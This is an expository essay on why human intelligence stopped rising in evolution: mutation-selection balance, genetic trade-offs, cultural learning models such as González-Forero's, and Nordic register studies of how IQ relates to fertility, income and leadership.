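These experiments show that better learning can harm other traits, but the harm may not last. Selection over a few dozen generations can only use gene variants that are already present, including those with bad side effects. Over longer periods, new mutations can reduce the side effects. Human ancestors had two million years for such mutations to arise, so the harm that better learning does in flies is a poor guide to the harm it does in people.

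### Autism and schizophrenia

Geneticists can't run such a breeding experiment on humans, but they can compare humans with other apes. Starr and Fraser (2025) studied gene activity in different kinds of neurons in *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type*. They found that the most common kind in the cortex, which carries signals between its areas, had changed unusually fast in human ancestors. In these neurons, genes that can cause autism when damaged tended to be less active in humans than in chimpanzees.

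To test whether selection caused this, they used data from tissue grown from fused human and chimpanzee stem cells:

1. Each cell contains both species' genes in the same surroundings. Differences in activity between the two copies of a gene must therefore come from the DNA, and not from age or diet.
2. Without selection, the human copy should be the less active one for about half of the genes, as in a series of coin flips.
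3. For 27 of the 32 autism-linked genes whose activity had changed in the human lineage, the human copy was less active. Genes that had changed in the chimpanzee lineage showed no such bias.

Starr and Fraser suggest that the change brought humans closer to a threshold for autism. One of the genes, *DLG4*, is 2.5 times less active in humans than in chimpanzees. If its activity is 100 in a chimpanzee, it is 40 in a human. Losing one of the gene's two copies would halve these to 50 and 20. If autism appeared when activity fell below 30, for example, the loss would cause it only in the human.

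The evidence that selection reduced the activity of these genes is fairly good, although the ape samples contained only four to seven animals. The reason for the reduction is unknown. Lower activity may have slowed brain development after birth or helped with language, in which case a higher risk of autism was a side effect of a useful change. It may also have compensated for some other change, such as the growth of the brain. No experiment has shown that it made anyone more intelligent. *Charting the human-specific properties of gene expression networks* also linked autism to human evolution, but through increased gene activity. In infants' immature myelin-producing cells, the genes that had become more active in humans included more autism risk genes than expected.

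Even if the evolution of greater intelligence raised our ancestors' risk of autism, living people who inherit more intelligence need not have a higher risk of mental illness. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 genes in which rare damage is more common among people with schizophrenia. Among 76,783 British adults, carriers of a variant that cuts short the protein made by any one of these genes had *g* scores 0.27 standard deviations lower, or about four IQ points. If inheriting more intelligence raised the risk of mental illness, one would expect variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia to raise intelligence too.

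The study left out people with a diagnosis of schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability, so illness and medication are unlikely explanations. Common variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia are also associated with lower test scores. Damage to the same genes seems to be able to both lower intelligence and raise the risk of illness. This doesn't settle how healthy the most intelligent people are, since we may learn little about variants that raise ability above the average by studying those that damage a gene.

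### The balance of mutation and selection

Shared damage fits a different explanation of why intelligence is not higher. Selection should use up the variation in a useful trait, because the best gene variants spread until everyone has them. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* therefore treats the large inherited differences in intelligence as a puzzle. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* summarises a solution proposed by Lars Penke and his colleagues, that so many genes affect intelligence that new mutations damage them faster than selection can remove the damage.

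Suppose a copy of a gene has a probability *u* of being damaged in each generation, and each damaged copy reduces its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*. If a share *q* of all copies is damaged, selection lowers that share by about *s*·*q* per generation while mutation raises it by about *u*. The two balance when *q* = *u*/*s*. With *u* at 1 in 100,000 and *s* at 1%, one copy in a thousand is damaged. If 10,000 genes are like this, the average person, who has two copies of each, carries 20 damaged copies. If *s* is only 0.1%, the average person carries 200, because milder defects accumulate when selection removes them more slowly.

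If trade-offs keep intelligence down, raising it makes some other trait worse. If harmful mutations keep it down, repairing them would raise intelligence and probably improve health as well.

*The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* (2014) found no relation between a person's total number of rare variants and cognitive ability. Much larger studies have since found that some rare variants do affect cognitive ability. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* examined 485,930 people and identified eight genes in which rare variants have large effects.

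Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, studied 6,495 British children. They scored each child's rare damaging variants, giving more weight to genes in which selection acts more strongly against damage. Children with higher scores had lower IQs on average, but rare variants that don't change a protein were not associated with IQ. At age four, the association with variants that disable a gene was about four times as strong near the bottom of the IQ range as near the top. By age 16, it was about equally strong at both ends. The results were similar when the researchers allowed for the parents' variants in 958 families, so family background is unlikely to explain these associations.

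The damage geneticists can identify so far is small. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding DNA account for 1% of the variation in adult cognitive performance. Fenner and colleagues looked at very rare variants in genes that tolerate damage badly. About 16% of people carried a variant that cuts a protein short, which lowers IQ by roughly one point, and about 20% carried a harmful change to a protein's building blocks, which lowers it by 0.6 points. Repairing all of these variants would raise the average IQ by only about 0.3 points.

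Mutations may do much more damage to intelligence than studies have found so far. Fenner and colleagues counted only variants that appeared no more than five times among some 400,000 people. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* reports that twin and sibling studies attribute 60% to 80% of the variation in general intelligence to genes, while common variants account for only 19%. *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* found that more than half of the genetic variation in intelligence comes from variants that standard gene tests capture poorly. Many of these variants are probably rare, but nobody knows how many are harmful.

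Mutation alone also can't explain a plateau. Once selection removes harmful mutations as fast as they arise, the damage stays about the same, but a new variant that raised intelligence could still spread. Average intelligence would stop rising only if such variants were scarce or selection for intelligence were weak.

### How much higher existing genes could take us

The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that if ordinary people carry many small defects, a person with far fewer could be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. In his simplest example, 10,000 variants each lower intelligence slightly, and each has a frequency of 10%. The average person carries 1,000 of them. The standard deviation of this number is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so someone with 900 is about three standard deviations above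 average in intelligence.

Removing all 1,000 would therefore raise intelligence by 1,000/30, or about 33 standard deviations. Hsu's rounder figure of 100 ignores how common the variants are. Both figures treat intelligence as entirely genetic. If genes account for half of the variation, the 33 falls to about 24. The probability that a person would carry none of the variants by chance is about 1 in 10^458.

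Hsu's estimate of 10,000 variants is uncertain. He compared the DNA of pairs of people, but the noise was larger than the signal, and he treats the result as closer to an upper limit. With 1,000 variants of the same frequency, the gain would still be about 10 standard deviations, or 7 if genes account for half of the variation.

Breeders have moved other traits this far. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the highest and lowest strains differ by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay almost one a day. But farmers feed and protect their hens. A wild bird that laid every day might not survive, so these examples don't show that the gains did no harm to other traits.

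Adding up small effects can also give absurd results. Hsu's method gave about the same number of variants for height as for intelligence. Even after allowing for environment, the sum implies that removing every variant that makes people shorter would add about two metres to the average person's height, but bones and hearts would presumably fail long before that.

Intelligence may have limits of its own, because each harmful variant removed might raise it less than the one before. In Hsu's example, almost everyone alive carries between 850 and 1,150 of these variants, so researchers can use data from living people to test at most the first 150 of the 1,000 removals. Hsu notes that when harmful variants are rare, their effects can appear to add up even if the underlying genes interact strongly. Some of the variants may also have unnoticed benefits.

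Even if the effects added up for only the first 250 removals, intelligence would rise by about six standard deviations, or 90 IQ points, assuming genes account for half of the variation. The average person would then match Hsu's guess for the IQ of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century.

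## The view that extra intelligence stopped paying

Greater intelligence has drawbacks involving energy, childbirth, the brain's wiring and harm to other traits, but its benefit may also have become too small. If a slightly cleverer forager no longer raised more children than her neighbours, even a minor drawback would have stopped intelligence from rising. That could happen if people copied what others had worked out, relied on knowledge their group already held, or had rivals who became cleverer too.

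### Copying what others invent

Suppose that a woman in a band of 25 invents a better way to prepare roots, worth 10 units of food to anyone who uses it. She gives up the equivalent of 12 units in time and risk to work it out, while each of the others gives up only 1 unit to copy it. The band gains 214 units in total, but the inventor ends up 2 units worse off, while each of her 24 neighbours gains 9. Genes that made her inventive would become rarer, even though the band would be better off with more people like her.

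The calculation changes when relatives copy the inventor, because they share many of her genes. Biologists count a full sibling's gain at half its value, so a sibling who gains 9 units by copying her adds 4.5 and turns her loss of 2 into a gain of 2.5. Free-riding therefore weakens selection for inventiveness but does not necessarily stop it. It matters most where inventors live among unrelated people and cannot keep their discoveries to themselves. *Animal and human innovation* notes that competition may reduce the benefit of innovating when individuals cannot protect what they gain from it.

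Copying is useful only when others have knowledge to copy. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that began with only copiers had almost no knowledge, and individuals who learned by themselves soon took over. Copying spread again once these learners had built up enough knowledge. Copiers could then improve on that knowledge without being inventive, by learning from the most knowledgeable people and occasionally making a lucky mistake.

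### Knowledge held by the group

Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich call a society that learns this way a collective brain. According to *Animal and human innovation*, they reject the idea that innovations come from unusually inventive individuals or require an understanding of why a technique works. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists ways culture makes knowledge easier to pass on, such as rules of thumb, simpler steps and teaching. If a skill becomes easier to learn, less able people can master it too, so being clever gives less of an advantage.

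But shared knowledge can also make a larger brain more useful, because there is more to store. This drives brain growth in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, where knowledge helps individuals survive and have offspring but cannot exceed the size of the brain that holds it. The probability of dying before reproducing is (*b*²/10,000)·e^(−*λa*/*b*), where *b* is brain size, *a* is knowledge and *λ* is how much knowledge helps survival. With *λ* at 1, an individual whose brain is size 50 and full of knowledge has a 9% risk of dying, while one with the same knowledge in a brain of size 60 has a 16% risk. A child who depends on copying and has the largest brain in her group faces this kind of added risk, because nobody can teach her enough to fill it.

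In this model, brains can keep growing only if the group's knowledge grows too. If people lose knowledge or pass it on less accurately, brains shrink. The paper also suggests that once something else, such as difficult births, stops brain growth, knowledge can still accumulate as people specialise, spend longer in education and have children later. This would explain how technology advanced over the last 50,000 years without larger brains, but it does not show that greater individual ability had stopped being useful, because a specialist still benefits from being good at her speciality.

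In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020), Markov and Markov also found that social learning can drive brain growth. In their simulations, this was more likely when some learned behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group. So shared knowledge may not replace individual ability, although Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues assumed that it does when they proposed that large societies allowed brains to shrink.

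### Rivalry for mates

In Gavrilets and Vose's model, a male's chance of winning a contest depends on how much better his social strategies are than his rival's. Two equally skilled males are equally likely to win, whether both are clever or both are dull. A male therefore has an advantage if he is cleverer than the others, but nobody wins more often when everyone improves. Abilities stop rising when slightly better odds in contests no longer make up for the lower survival that comes with a larger brain.

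In Gavrilets and Vose's model, intelligence stopped rising at a lower level when an unbeaten male could fertilise fewer females. When they cut that number from 20 to 5, average learning ability fell from 0.36 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average number of strategies a brain could hold fell from 57.0 to 47.5. Both fell by only about a sixth, although the number of females fell by three quarters. The model also allowed no brain to hold more than 64 strategies, which partly explains why the rise stopped.

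Gavrilets and Vose therefore expect intelligence to decline in modern societies, where social success brings fewer extra children and ideas are so common that even slow learners pick them up. Gavrilets told PhysOrg.com that he had not expected this result (*The evolution of intelligence, and why our brains have shrunk*, 2006). But he and Vose warn against applying the model directly to human history, and the model leaves out competition among females.

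### González-Forero's model

Mauricio González-Forero's model includes cooperation and rivalry as well as the struggle to find food alone, and it predicts brain size in kilograms. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, used it to ask which of these challenges would produce a brain like ours. The model follows simulated females from birth:

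1. Each female's energy supply depends on her body size and on how well she obtains food. Her mother helps her while she is young.
2. She first uses this energy to maintain the tissue she already has. A kilogram of brain needs about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue.
3. She uses the rest to grow. Her genes determine how much goes to her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body at each age.
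4. Her brain uses half of its energy to learn and remember skills, so an adult's skill is proportional to the size of her brain.
5. The more reproductive tissue she has, the more offspring she produces. Growth plans that lead to more offspring spread until no alternative does better.

She gets food by meeting four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone, facing nature with a partner, competing alone against one rival, and competing with a partner against two. Her chance of success is *c*/(*c* + *d*), where *c* is her side's competence and *d* is the difficulty. Competence is e^(0.6*x*), where *x* is her skill or, if she has a partner, the geometric mean of their two skills. The difficulty is the rivals' competence when she competes, and is fixed at 1.15 when she faces nature (González-Forero, 2024, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*).

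At the adult human skill level in the model, *x* = 3.92, these formulas give the following chances of success:

| Challenge | Everyone at the usual skill | She alone has 10% more skill | Everyone has 10% more skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 90.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| With a partner against nature | 90.1% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| Alone against a rival | 50.0% | 55.9% | 50.0% |
| With a partner against two rivals | 50.0% | 52.9% | 50.0% |

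In the model, cooperation halves the reward for being cleverer, because half the benefit of an individual's skill depends on her partner. More cooperation therefore leads to smaller brains. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) describes this effect as freeloading on the intelligence of others. Naked mole rats, which are extremely cooperative, have the smallest brains relative to body size of any mole rat. But mammals whose mothers have help caring for the young tend to have larger brains, so the kind of cooperation matters.

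Competing alone brings the largest individual gain, but half of all attempts fail however clever everyone becomes. Females therefore get less energy, and either evolve larger brains and smaller bodies than ours or stop growing and reproduce early.

González-Forero and Gardner tried every mix of challenges in steps of 10%. The mix that best matched modern humans was 60% individuals against nature, 30% partners together against nature and 10% pairs against rival pairs, with no one-to-one competition. That mix produced a brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with 1.31 in real women. For Neanderthals, whose brains were larger, the best mix was 80% individuals against nature and 20% partners together against nature. Human-sized brains evolved only when the reward for additional skill fell slowly as skill increased. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept the reward high by giving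 skilled people more to learn.

With the human mix, if only one female had a 10% larger brain, she would obtain about 2% more energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, so maintaining the extra tissue would also take about 2%. Growth stops roughly where the energy gained equals the energy needed for maintenance, so neither alone explains the halt.

The benefit curve in this model is also close to flat, since even a perfectly skilled forager would get only about 10% more energy. But this result is built into the model, which fixes the amount of food she can obtain. She can't increase the supply by inventing a fishing net or planting crops. The model therefore shows what follows if the benefits of skill level off, but it isn't evidence that they did.

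### The brain as a by-product

The model's close match to real brains is less impressive than it looks. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, explain that they took 12 of the model's 26 parameters from measurements but chose others to match how humans grow. They found the mix of challenges by searching for the one that best fitted adult brains and bodies, and they know of no data on how early humans divided their time. The model also fits some of the history badly. For example, average brain size swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams on the way to *Homo habilis*.

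In the model, the human brain is a by-product of selection for fertility. Survival is the same for everyone, and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and not on brains. Brains evolve to be larger because, when food is hard to get and learning remains beneficial, the same genetic changes tend to increase both brain size and the number of follicles.

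Intelligence is still useful in the model, because a larger brain holds more skill, skill brings in more food, and the food helps to grow follicles. If skill brought in no food, there would be no reason to grow a brain that uses so much energy. The brain is called a by-product because the model assumes that skill cannot affect survival or fertility in any other way. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say that a later version could let intelligence improve survival directly.

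Their estimate of the brain's overall effect on fitness, including indirect effects, is more relevant to whether extra intelligence stopped being beneficial. The effect was usually positive when brains were the size of *Homo habilis*'s and slightly negative once they reached modern size. Slightly smaller brains would then have raised fitness, but they did not evolve, because genes in the model control how energy is divided, not brain size itself.

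Other researchers doubt that finding food was the main reason for brain growth. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* calls the evidence for this explanation relatively weak. The size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, does not seem to correlate with several measures of diet and habitat, and skull capacity is much more closely related to population density than to climate. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles object to such comparisons in general, because larger brains may have made larger groups possible rather than the other way round.

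### Ability and number of children today

The most direct test would be to measure the abilities of people who live by foraging and count their surviving children. Much larger samples are available in Scandinavia, where armies tested most young men for decades. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2023) covers 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. Men with higher scores became fathers later but had more children overall. If every child inherited their father's score, the average would rise by about half an IQ point per generation.

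Most of this difference came from the lowest-scoring men, who were more likely to have no children. Among fathers, higher scorers were more likely to have a second child, but lower scorers were more likely to go on to have larger families.

*Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) compared brothers, which removes many differences in family background. Men in the lowest category of ability had 0.56 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while those in the highest had only 0.09 more. The summary published with the paper's supplementary material gives 0.14 instead of 0.09. By either figure, the number of children rises with ability mostly below the average, as one would expect if the benefit of intelligence levels off.

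Genetic studies suggest the opposite. Bratsberg and Rogeberg cite a 2017 study by Augustine Kong and colleagues, which found that gene variants linked to more schooling were becoming rarer in Iceland, at a rate that would lower average IQ by 0.3 points per decade. They also cite British data that show a similar trend. These results need not contradict the Scandinavian ones, because the Norwegian and Swedish studies cover only men, and other research has found that the link between higher ability and fewer children is stronger among women. Variants linked to schooling also affect more than intelligence. The overall direction of selection in Norway is therefore unknown.

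Modern birth records are weak evidence of whether intelligence helped our ancestors leave more descendants. People today can use contraception, many postpone children to study, and nearly all children in rich countries survive whether or not their parents are good at finding food. Among foragers, that skill could decide whether a child lived. Selection can also change quickly. Akbari and colleagues found a rise in genetic scores for test performance in West Eurasia, but it faded within the last 2,000 years. Birth records from the twentieth century therefore cannot show what selection favoured 50,000 years ago.

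## How far intelligence predicts income, jobs and leadership

Income and rank are poor guides to what natural selection favoured among foragers, but they can show whether extra intelligence still helps people today. Researchers have linked army test scores, like those used in the Scandinavian studies of fertility, to tax records to look for a point past which more intelligence brings little further benefit.

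### Schooling, jobs and pay

Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, collected correlations between test scores and many kinds of success. They come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The figures for education, occupation and income are from his own meta-analysis of 2007:

| Outcome | Correlation with test scores |
|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 |
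| Status of occupation | 0.43 |
| Productivity of a group the person leads | 0.33 |
| Promotions at work | 0.28 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.20 |
| Rating as a leader by the group's members | 0.17 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 |
| Happiness | 0.05 |

No single factor predicts income well. In Strenze's comparison, education was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.29. Parents' income and intelligence test scores each had a correlation of 0.20, and conscientiousness only 0.07. According to PsyPost's *Specific cognitive skills rival general intelligence in predicting socioeconomic success*, general intelligence has a very small effect on income before the age of 25 and a much larger one later, so studies of young workers understate the link.

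Test scores predict success even after researchers adjust for parents' education, occupation and income, although family background also has an effect of its own. Well-off parents might contribute to the correlation by helping their children both to score well and to earn well. But Strenze points out that if this explained all of it, parents' status should predict success better than test scores do, and it doesn't. *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (Deutschmann, Becker and Wu, 2025) followed 4,387 Germans and found that intelligence in late childhood predicted adult income and status better than family background did. *More than general intelligence* cites comparisons within families that also suggest intelligence has a causal effect.

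Much of intelligence's effect on earnings comes through schooling. Falch and Sandgren (2008), in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, found this using ability measured at age ten, before children choose how long to stay in education. Some of the higher pay may therefore reward the qualification rather than better work. Strenze describes an extreme version, in which universities and employers select people by test score, so a high score brings success whatever the test measures.

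### What a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 means

Suppose that ability and success both follow a bell curve and that the relation between them is a straight line. With a correlation of 0.3, people one standard deviation above average in ability are on average 0.3 standard deviations above average in success. The table shows what this implies for individuals and for groups:

| Correlation | Variation in success that ability accounts for | Chance that the cleverer of two random people is more successful | Share of people with an IQ of 100 in the top tenth for success | Share of people with an IQ of 130 in the top tenth |
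|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% | 9% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% | 8% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 7% | 37% |

With a correlation of 0.3, IQ predicts which of two people will do better only a little more reliably than a coin toss, but it matters a great deal across large groups. Of a thousand people with an IQ of 130, about 240 would reach the top tenth, compared with 90 of a thousand people with an IQ of 100. The other 760 people with an IQ of 130 would not, so plenty of very clever people would have ordinary careers.

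### The dispute over job performance

For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Paul Sackett and his colleagues have since lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts it at 0.22 in data from this century.

The dispute over how well test scores predict job performance is mostly about a statistical correction. Employers can only rate the work of people they hired. If they hired by test score, everyone on the staff scored fairly high, and this narrow range weakens the correlation between scores and job ratings. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants.

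Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that this adjustment has usually been far too large. In many of the studies, researchers tested existing employees, whom the firm had probably chosen in some other way, such as by interview. Suppose that a firm hires half of its applicants and that the correlation among those hired is 0.20:

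- If the firm hired by the test itself, the spread of scores among its staff is only 60% of the spread among applicants. The correction raises the correlation to about 0.32.
- If it hired by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the spread is still more than 90% of the original. The correction raises the correlation only to about 0.22.

Sackett and colleagues found no other hiring method that correlates much more than 0.5 with ability tests, so the second case is already generous. In their revised estimates, structured interviews predict job performance best.

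*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that employers have long considered mental ability one of the most important predictors, so they may have used similar tests to hire the people in these studies. It adds that the new estimates don't account for job complexity. Riot IQ's *Exploring the Link Between IQ and Success* cites a 2008 analysis in which the correlation was 0.68 for the most complex jobs and 0.50 for the least complex. Those figures also depend on large corrections, but the correlation might still rise with job complexity if the corrections were smaller. If so, an average over all jobs may understate the correlation for surgeons and overstate it for porters.

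Tests have some practical value even if the lower estimates are right. An employer who hires the higher-scoring half of applicants would raise average performance by 0.41 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.51, by 0.25 if it is 0.31, and by 0.18 if it is 0.22.

### The highest earners in Sweden

These correlations describe the whole range of ability, so they could hide a levelling off at the top. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, looked for one among Swedish men:

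1. They took scores from the army's compulsory test at age 18 or 19. According to CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you’re smarter?*, it covered verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic. The army combined the results into a score from 1 to 9.
2. They started with 670,203 men who had joined the labour market between 1991 and 2003. They kept the 59,387 Swedish-born men who had taken the test in years when nearly everyone took it, and whose work they could follow for 11 years around the age of 40. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) quotes these rules.
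3. They sorted the men by average wage over the 11 years and calculated the average test score at each wage level.

Over most of the income range, better-paid men had higher intelligence test scores. Above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the average man in the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023).

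Keuschnigg and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern for occupational prestige. They conclude that family resources or luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does. They based their prediction partly on simulations that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. In one simulation, each success makes the next more likely, so a moderately able person with a few lucky early successes can overtake a brilliant one. Because moderately able people are far more common, they make up most of those at the very top.

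### What a straight line would predict

The relation between ability and income need not level off for a country's best-paid people to have an average IQ of only about 115, one standard deviation above the mean. If income follows a bell curve, the top 1% of earners average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in income. With a straight-line relation and a correlation of 0.4, their average ability is 0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 116. About one in eight of them would have a below-average IQ.

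The same line predicts an average IQ of about 108 at the 90th percentile of income, and about 8 points more, or half a standard deviation, in the top 1%. In Sweden, the average did not rise between these two groups, because men around the 90th percentile already scored about as high as the line predicts for the top 1%.

Chance can't explain why average intelligence scores stop rising among the highest earners in Sweden. The top 1% of earners includes about 590 men, enough to measure their average score to within about 0.04 standard deviations. The slight dip at the very top is less certain.

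Ordinary luck can't explain the flattening at the top either. If luck also follows a bell curve and affects everyone equally, it makes the line less steep but leaves it straight. For the line to flatten only at the top, luck or family connections must matter more there than lower down, as they do when one success leads to another.

### Finland and Norway

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no such flattening in Finland or Norway. *Steeper at the Top*, their study of more than 350,000 men in each country, reports that the top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher than middle earners, according to Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Average scores rose most steeply with income among the highest earners. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost none of the top earners had very low scores.

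Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, gives more detail for Finland, where he compared test scores with earnings from age 35 to 45. His results for high earners are close to those of a straight line with a correlation of 0.4:

| Position in earnings | Average IQ on the straight line | Average percentile in ability on the straight line | Average percentile in ability, Finnish men |
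|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 105 | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 108 | 65 | 68 |
| Top 1% | 116 | 78 | 80 |

The line in this table also gets steeper towards the top when plotted against percentiles. Incomes are much further apart at the top than in the middle, so moving from the 98th to the 99th percentile is a bigger step than from the 50th to the 51st. The steepness in Finland is therefore evidence against a levelling off, but it doesn't show that intelligence matters more at the top than elsewhere.

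Terviö's main measure of ability gives the most weight to the parts of the test that best predict earnings, which could exaggerate the link between ability and earnings. But the Finnish army's own nine-point score, which isn't weighted this way, rises with earnings in the same way. Statistics Finland replaces every wage in the top 1% with the median of that group, which can hide differences among the best-paid men and so makes his result harder to detect.

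In all three countries, the top earners' average ability is roughly one standard deviation above the middle. The ability of men who earn slightly less differs between countries, most clearly in the share with the highest possible test score. In Finland, this share climbs to 29% among the top 1% of earners, while in Sweden it stays level from the 90th to the 97th percentile of earnings and then falls steeply.

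### Why the results differ

Terviö calls the difference a mystery. Any explanation has to affect mainly the top tenth of earners, because the Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same below that. There are several candidates:

- **Choice of men.** The Swedish sample is only 9% of those who joined the labour market in the period. Some had taken the test in the 1970s, so they were over 30 when they joined. Terviö's main sample includes most native-born Finnish men of the same ages.
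- **Career stage.** Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* suggests that the Swedish results include men at an earlier stage of their careers, when ability matters less for pay. But the main results for both countries cover ages 35 to 45.
- **Taxes.** Business owners can take income as capital gains, which the wage data miss. Bastani and Waldenström (2020), in *The Ability Gradient in Bunching*, found that abler Swedes more often keep their taxable income right at a threshold where the tax rate changes. If abler Swedes also report less of a very high income as wages, the top of the wage list would lose some of its cleverest men. In Finland, however, leaving out business income made little difference.
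- **Motivation.** Swedish men took the test before military service and Finnish men during it. Future top earners in Sweden may have made less effort, but there is no direct evidence that they did.
- **The test itself.** A quarter of the Swedish test covered technical comprehension, which the Finnish and Norwegian tests left out. PsyPost reports that technical ability goes with higher income in people's early twenties but with no gain, or even a loss, later on. The Finnish and Norwegian tests included arithmetic instead, and in Finland arithmetic had the strongest link to earnings.

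The last of these could matter most at the top if lawyers and managers hold more of the best-paid jobs than engineers do. *More than general intelligence* reports that engineers score high in technical ability and lawyers score low. Reanalysing the Swedish data without the technical part would test this directly.

High pay may also really depend less on ability in Sweden than in Finland and Norway. Böhm, in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must*, found that pay in Swedish finance rose sharply over several decades while the ability of its workers did not, even at the top. This could explain the contrast with Finland and Norway only if finance or similar industries account for more of the top earners in Sweden.

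A general levelling off is unlikely, because data from two large national registers conflict with the result from one smaller Swedish sample. That result may still be right for Sweden, or for the kind of men in the sample.

### Ability given income, and income given ability

Even if the Swedish result is right, it doesn't show that extra intelligence brings no extra income. Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how intelligent people are at each income. To find out whether income levels off as intelligence rises, one has to look at how much people earn at each level of intelligence.

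Take 1,000 men, of whom 900 have an IQ of 100 and 100 have an IQ of 130. Suppose that the cleverer men are four times as likely to become high earners, and also four times as likely to become top earners:

| Income group | Men with an IQ of 100 | Men with an IQ of 130 | Average IQ of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 45 of 900 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 109 |
| Top earners | 9 of 900 (1%) | 4 of 100 (4%) | 109 |

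Average IQ is the same in both groups, yet being cleverer greatly improves a man's chances of reaching either. The example shows that an IQ above 115 could raise earnings a lot even if high earners average no more than 115, contrary to what Persistent Ruminator argues. Very clever people are so rare that they can do far better than others and still be a minority among the rich.

If income rose with IQ in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.4, the cleverest 1% would have incomes averaging only 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 86th percentile. Most of them would not be among the richest, even though each extra IQ point would bring the same expected gain in income.

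Terviö also looked at how income varies with ability in Finland, and found that average earnings rose with test scores across the whole range, slightly more steeply near the top. Among the top-scoring 1% of men, about 11% of yearly wages were in the top 1% for all Finnish wage earners. *Steeper at the Top* likewise found that earnings rose fastest among the highest scorers in both countries. Terviö cites a similar result for inventions. About 7% of the men with the highest score for spatial reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

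Such gains can be constant as a percentage but rising in dollars. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* lists American estimates of how much one extra IQ point raises earnings, which range from about 1% to 2.4%. At 2% a point, someone with an IQ of 100 who earns $40,000 would earn $53,800 with an IQ of 115 and $72,500 with an IQ of 130. Each 15 points adds the same percentage, but the first 15 add $13,800 and the next 15 add $18,600. Estimates of this kind usually assume the same percentage at every level of IQ, so they can't show whether the gains level off. The Nordic registers can show this because they give average earnings at each level of ability.

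The top 1% in ability begins at an IQ of about 135, and the registers contain too few people far above that to compare them with one another. The nine-point scores are coarser still. *Cognitive Ability in Late Adolescence and Disability Pension in Middle Age* reports that the highest Swedish score covers everyone with an IQ above about 126. The data therefore show no sign that income levels off below an IQ of around 135, but studies of exceptionally gifted people are needed to test whether an IQ of 160 brings a higher income than one of 140.

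### Leadership and wealth

Intelligence predicts leadership about as well as it predicts income. In Strenze's list, its correlation with becoming a group's leader is 0.25. If one person in ten leads and the relation is linear, leaders would have an average IQ of about 107, and most groups would contain someone smarter than the leader.

Leaders' intelligence correlates more strongly with how much their groups produce (0.33) than with how group members rate them (0.17). So intelligence may improve a leader's results more than her popularity, although the 0.33 figure comes from only 14 studies. If groups choose leaders partly by popularity, they will often pass over people who would have led them better.

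In Sweden, political office follows the same pattern as other prestigious jobs. Linköping University reports that among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament, differences in prestige are unrelated to ability. Because this compares politicians with other professions, it doesn't show whether cleverer politicians win more elections or govern better.

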